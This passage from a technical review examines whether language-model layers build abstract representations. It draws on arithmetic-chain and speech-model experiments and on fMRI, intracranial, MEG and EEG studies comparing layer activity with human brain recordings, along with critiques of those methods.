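With two steps, the intermediate result was readable from the vectors and affected the answer. When Liang and Pan changed an earlier input, restoring the hidden state just before the first vector could bring accuracy back to 100 percent. The last input reached the answer by a separate, direct route. With three steps, both intermediate results were readable. With four or more, only the last one or two were readable. Giving the model more vectors or more layers didn't reliably extend the chain.

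The arithmetic may allow this shortcut. With modulus 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 7 and 12 into 21. Of the 49 possible nonzero multipliers, 29 merge different values like this, so recent inputs often determine much of the answer. With a prime modulus such as 47, none do. Accuracy fell sharply for prime moduli, and the late intermediate results were no longer readable. The model composed results over short chains but relied on compression for longer ones, so a correct answer to a long problem doesn't show that it completed every step.

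### Starting from sound instead of words

Models that process sound come closer to the traditional picture of layered abstraction. Harwath and colleagues studied two models that receive sound and images without the separate encoder network that normally turns these inputs into more abstract representations. They compared the models' hidden states for recorded speech with several descriptions of the same recordings.

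In Gemma-4 12B, which receives raw sound waves, the representations were most similar to the energy at different sound frequencies at layer 3, with a score of 0.95 out of 1. Similarity to phones, the individual speech sounds, peaked at layer 8, and similarity to word identity peaked at layer 9. Similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence began to rise at layer 10 and stayed high through the rest of the model. The order was similar in Inkling-Small, whose input already contains frequency information, with phones peaking at layer 7 and words at layer 9.

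The sequence isn't a perfect hierarchy, because parts of speech and categories of word meaning peaked together with word identity rather than after it. The measurements also don't show that the models compute words from their representations of phones, because the researchers did not remove those representations and check whether the representations of words disappeared.

Another experiment shows that the early layers can work separately on each kind of input. Harwath and colleagues gave the models questions that required both an image and a recording. They processed the text, image and sound separately up to a chosen layer and then combined the hidden states. Accuracy stayed close to normal if they did this by layer 12. When they did it later, accuracy fell from about 40 percent to 25 percent, the level of chance, in Gemma, and from about 44 to 37 percent in Inkling-Small. The models therefore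 need enough later layers to combine what the early layers have extracted.

The researchers also trained smaller networks to imitate Gemma's first 12 layers on sound. A network about 7 percent as large kept much of the performance. The smaller networks were narrower but still had 12 layers, so the experiment shows that the processing needs few parameters but doesn't show whether it could be done in fewer steps.

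Gemma's representation of speech corresponds most closely to words after about nine layers, whereas a text token entering the same layers already identifies a word or part of one. The ordered progression from sound to sentence meaning therefore reflects the form of the input as well as the depth of the network.

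## Comparing layers with recordings of the human brain

The human brain also turns words into meaning, and researchers can record its activity while people listen or read. If a layer's hidden states match activity in brain areas that process meaning, that may be a sign that the layer represents meaning too.

### How an encoding model works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers scan volunteers while they hear a story, run a language model on the same text, and then fit an encoding model, which predicts each voxel's activity from the hidden states of one layer. If h_t is the layer's hidden state at time t and y_t is the voxel's activity, they look for the weights w that minimize

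Σ (y_t − w · h_t)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalizes large weights, which reduces overfitting. The researchers then use w to predict activity for text they held out. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the layer's brain score. Blood flow responds slowly, so encoding models for fMRI often use hidden states from several earlier moments, such as two, four, six and eight seconds before each measurement.

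An encoding model is a linear probe with brain recordings as its labels, so it has the same limitations as other linear probes. In particular, a layer's activations can accurately predict a voxel's activity even if the language model has not yet computed the feature that the voxel responds to.

### Why the middle layers predict best

In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) trained 36 transformers with 4 to 12 layers and compared them with brain recordings of 102 people reading isolated Dutch sentences. In all 36, the middle layers matched the recordings best. For fMRI, the middle layers scored on average 0.031 higher than the input layer and 0.011 higher than the output layer. These differences are small, but the scores themselves are also low. A middle layer of one typical model scored 0.048, and even predicting one person's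 activity from other people's gave only 0.060.

Models that predicted words more accurately tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.57 for fMRI. Caucheteux and King concluded that similarity to the brain depends mainly on how well a model predicts words from context. However, the most accurate models had slightly lower brain scores than some less accurate ones. The differences between layers also fit this explanation poorly, because a model's last layer predicts words best but doesn't have the highest brain score.

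In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) asked whether abstraction better explains the middle-layer peak. They used fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories, and built encoding models from three OPT models and Pythia-6.9B. They also measured each layer's intrinsic dimension on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and used a tuned lens to find how well each layer predicted the next token.

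Intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues had found that grammar and meaning become decodable from the representations. Cheng and Antonello therefore treated high intrinsic dimension as a sign of abstract features. They correlated intrinsic dimension with brain scores across the layers of each model, and did the same with two other measures of dimension.

| Measure of dimension | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
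|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The participation ratio is an effective number of directions, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. A few directions with very large variance can dominate it, which might explain the exception in Pythia.

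In OPT-1.3B, the brain score peaked at layer 17 of 24, where the tuned lens's prediction error began to fall sharply. Cheng and Antonello infer that the model first composes words into abstract features, which raises both the dimension and the brain score, and then converts these features into a prediction, which lowers both. The transition between the two phases was more gradual in Pythia.

They also examined nine stages of Pythia's training, from 1,000 to 143,000 steps. Brain scores and intrinsic dimension grew together, with a correlation of 0.94 across layers and stages, and both eventually peaked at layer 13. The layer that best predicted the brain recordings tended to be earlier in models that were larger or had trained for longer. Cheng and Antonello suggest that models learn to complete the first phase in fewer layers.

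The correlations across layers are weaker evidence than they look, because two curves that rise and then fall tend to be correlated even if they measure unrelated things. In a 24-layer model, two parabolas that peak at layers 12 and 14 have a correlation of 0.82. The training results are better evidence, since the layer where dimension peaks changed during training, so the architecture doesn't fix it. But many properties of a model improve during training, and these results come from one model and three listeners.

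*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) extended the work to six language models, three speech models, and recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. Across the language models' layers, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and brain score was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for the electrodes. The correlations between prediction error and brain score were −0.63 and −0.31, where −1 would fit the prediction account perfectly. When the researchers used both variables to explain the fMRI scores of all nine models, prediction error contributed almost nothing.

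They also fine-tuned one layer of a speech model, WavLM, to predict fMRI activity. The layer's intrinsic dimension rose, and probes could decode more information about meaning from it. This is causal evidence that training a layer to match brain activity can add semantic content, but it doesn't show that semantic content produced the original match between language models and the brain.

Other comparisons found the peak elsewhere. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compared embeddings of image captions with activity in visual areas that respond to places, faces and bodies. Brain scores peaked after the high-dimensional phase. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found that scores for models that generate text from left to right rose steadily with depth.

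### Whether high dimension alone raises the score

A layer that varies in more directions gives the encoding model more independent features to predict from, so it might predict brain activity better whatever it represents. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested this by giving each word a random vector, passing it through a random nonlinear map, and increasing the number of outputs. The fMRI score of these random features rose with their intrinsic dimension but levelled off at about 0.04, while layers of real models with lower intrinsic dimension scored above 0.1. They conclude that high intrinsic dimension is a by-product of learning rich features and doesn't itself cause a high fMRI score.

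In another test, Parra reduced the number of dimensions in the hidden states, and the correlations between models and brains persisted. Both tests make it unlikely that the number of dimensions alone explains the scores, but they don't identify which learned features do. *Back to the Feature* argues that a single score also doesn't show which parts of the vector produce the match.

### Later layers and later brain activity

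fMRI is too slow to follow the processing of a single word. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, instead used electrodes that doctors had placed on the brains of nine epilepsy patients for clinical reasons. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers fitted separate encoding models for each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and for times from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after, in steps of 25 milliseconds. For each layer, they found the time at which it best predicted brain activity.

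If the brain's processing follows the order of the layers, later layers should match later activity. The table gives the correlation between a layer's number and the time when it best matches brain activity, for the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly.

| Brain area | Electrodes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | no clear order |
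| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

In the temporal pole, the first layer matched activity best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. Llama 2 gave similar results. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the layers also reached their best matches in order, but the middle layers matched activity most closely, with layer 22 scoring highest. Goldstein and colleagues found this order over time within a single brain area, and suggest that such an area may resemble a recurrent network, which reuses the same circuitry at successive moments, more closely than a stack of layers.

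The order might arise simply because early layers represent the previous word and late layers the current one, and the listener hears the words in that order. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by mixing the first and last layers in varying proportions. The real layers followed the timing of brain activity significantly better, so a simple blend of the first and last layers can't explain the order. The real layers could still shift from one word to the next in a less regular way, so the control doesn't fully separate abstraction from prediction.

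In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested whether deeper layers match later brain activity in a wider range of models. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, to record three people listening to ten hours of audiobooks. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of the brain activity it matched best was 0.99. Averaging removes much of the scatter, and the correlation uses only nine layers, but the result was also significant in each model separately. Untrained models showed no such order.

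The correlation rose with model size, from 0.44 (not significant) in the smallest Pythia model to 0.96 in the largest. It also rose with context, from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words in Llama-3.2 3B, which fits the idea that deeper layers build on context. The order was also present for words the model predicted poorly, with a correlation of 0.83, so it doesn't require successful prediction.

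The order was much weaker in BERT and RoBERTa, although their overall match with the brain was similar. BERT also tends to represent grammar before meaning, so if a shared progression from simple to abstract features produced the order, BERT should show it too. Part of the order in left-to-right models may therefore come from their shift towards the next word. But BERT's vectors contain information about words that the listener hasn't heard yet, which could disturb the timing and weaken the order.

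### Word position, word rate and fixed word vectors

Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring moments in a recording look alike. If researchers assign moments to the training and test sets at random, many test moments fall next to training moments, and an encoding model can score well without representing language. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than language models did when the split was random.

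With continuous stretches of test data, sentence length and a word's position in the sentence fully accounted for the match between untrained models and brain recordings. These two variables and fixed word vectors also explained most of the score for trained models, and context and sentence structure added a little more. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* reports a similar result on three widely used datasets, where position and word rate predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did.

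These objections apply to some results more than others. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested their fMRI encoding models on stories not used in training, which avoids the problem of neighbouring moments. Word rate is the same for every layer, so it can more easily explain why all layers score above zero than why the middle ones score highest. It could still affect the ranking if it is easier to decode from some layers than from others.

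Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, challenge the ranking of layers by how well they predict brain activity. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and held out whole scanning runs for testing. In most of the 416 brain regions, most pairs of layers in a multilingual BERT didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted activity. Deeper layers also didn't consistently match higher-level regions across the languages.

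Fixed word vectors from FastText, a separate program, predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT's last layer did. In 46 brain regions, BERT's last layer added information that its input embedding lacked, so context had some value. Intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12 and didn't follow how well each layer predicted brain activity. Yang and colleagues call the prediction scores across layers U-shaped but also say that the middle layers predicted best, so the shape is unclear.

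Their model received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while Cheng and Antonello gave theirs at least 256 tokens. Raugel and colleagues found that context strengthens the order of layers, so the shorter context may have hidden some differences. Even so, the disagreement shows that the middle-layer peak depends on the model and the method.

Even a reliable peak wouldn't by itself show abstraction, because brain activity reflects much besides meaning. Yang and colleagues found their highest scores in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. Before Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello fine-tuned a speech model, its match with brain recordings also came mainly from low-level similarity to auditory cortex.

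### A task based on abstract patterns

A reasoning task can test for abstraction more directly than a story. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) showed 25 people rows of icons that followed patterns such as ABCDDCBA, with the last icon missing. The participants chose the missing icon from four options while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG) and a camera tracked their eyes. Eight language models received the same problems with words in place of icons. People averaged 82 percent correct, the three models with about 70 billion parameters scored 75 to 82 percent, and the other five scored below 40 percent.

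The researchers used 400 problems, 50 for each of eight patterns. At each layer, they measured how much the hidden states differed between every pair of problems. They then correlated these differences with an ideal table containing 0 for pairs with the same pattern and 1 for pairs with different patterns. The correlation was negligible in the early layers, peaked on average at 48 percent of the depth, and then declined. Models with a higher peak also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71.

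Pinier and colleagues compared the models with people by averaging the hidden states in each model's best layer for each pattern. They did the same with EEG signals recorded from the front of the head as participants looked at the icons. They then correlated the differences between patterns in the models with those in the EEG. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and none was significant. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, so the test could easily miss a real similarity.

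The correlations were consistently higher than those for brain activity at rest or around the button press. Pinier and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test treats the eight models as independent evidence. All eight were compared with the same averaged human data, so a chance resemblance to that data could recur in every model.

The patterns also differ in simpler ways, such as how many distinct icons they contain. AAABAAAB has two and ABCDEEDC has five, so a model or a brain that registered only the amount of repetition would separate some patterns without representing their rules. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows a related problem with images, where this type of comparison can give high scores to two systems that classify objects in very different ways.

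Pinier and colleagues compared the EEG with only each model's best layer, so their data can't show whether the middle layers resemble human brain activity more than the early or late ones do. The experiment's evidence for a middle-layer peak comes only from the models.
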